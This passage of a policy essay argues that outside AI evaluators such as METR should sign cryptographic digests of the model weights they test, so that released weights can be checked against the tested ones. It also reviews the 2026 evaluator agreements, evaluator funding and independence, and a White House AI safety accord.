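Outside evaluators with access inside the company are a better choice. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They work on Anthropic's hardware, though, so a METR signing key should be kept on a device that METR owns.

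Model architecture is off limits to METR's researchers, and weight files usually reveal some of it through the names and sizes of their layers. This seems solvable, because METR could run a small program that reads the files and shows only the digest. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrow redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and a digest doesn't seem to fall into any of them.

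METR might reasonably hesitate to take the role, because people could read its signature as approval of the model, and an evaluator who can block a release shares responsibility for the decision. In its signed statement, METR should therefore claim only that it tested the files with a specific digest.

SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, would be less suitable for now because it needs permission to publish. A government body would be more independent of Anthropic, but it might be slow, and some customers would worry that the government wanted its own backdoor.

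Some projects already divide this kind of authority. Sigstore describes a scheme in which any change to its most important keys requires signatures from three of five holders, who are spread across organisations and countries or regions. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres in which proof of what is running on sensitive components depends on at least two independent vendors, though Apple alone still approves the software.

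### The evaluator agreements of 2026

Anthropic's agreement with METR grew out of a September commitment to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News. The week the METR agreement was announced, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters later reported concern, in a story carried by CNA, that the companies choose their own evaluators.

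Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They would be well placed to record a checkpoint's digest and compare it with that of the released weights, but Anthropic doesn't list this among their tasks. The company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. METR's proposals, as CNA summarises them, cover staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, but not released weights.

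Financial ties also make it harder for evaluators to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to have an independent outsider assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). None of the four commitments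 mentions comparing released weights with tested ones. An auditor could examine a developer's digest check if there was one, but the accord doesn't require developers to have one.

The accord also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In November, Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could satisfy the accord with very different levels of scrutiny. She wants reports to state what the assessors examined and what they left out.

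For a model, that statement should include the digests of the tested files. Desai welcomes a new certification scheme that retests AI agents every quarter, but a developer could replace the weights several times between tests. The signatories have agreed to meet and set standards. They could require every assessor's report to list the tested digests and every developer to explain any difference from them at release.
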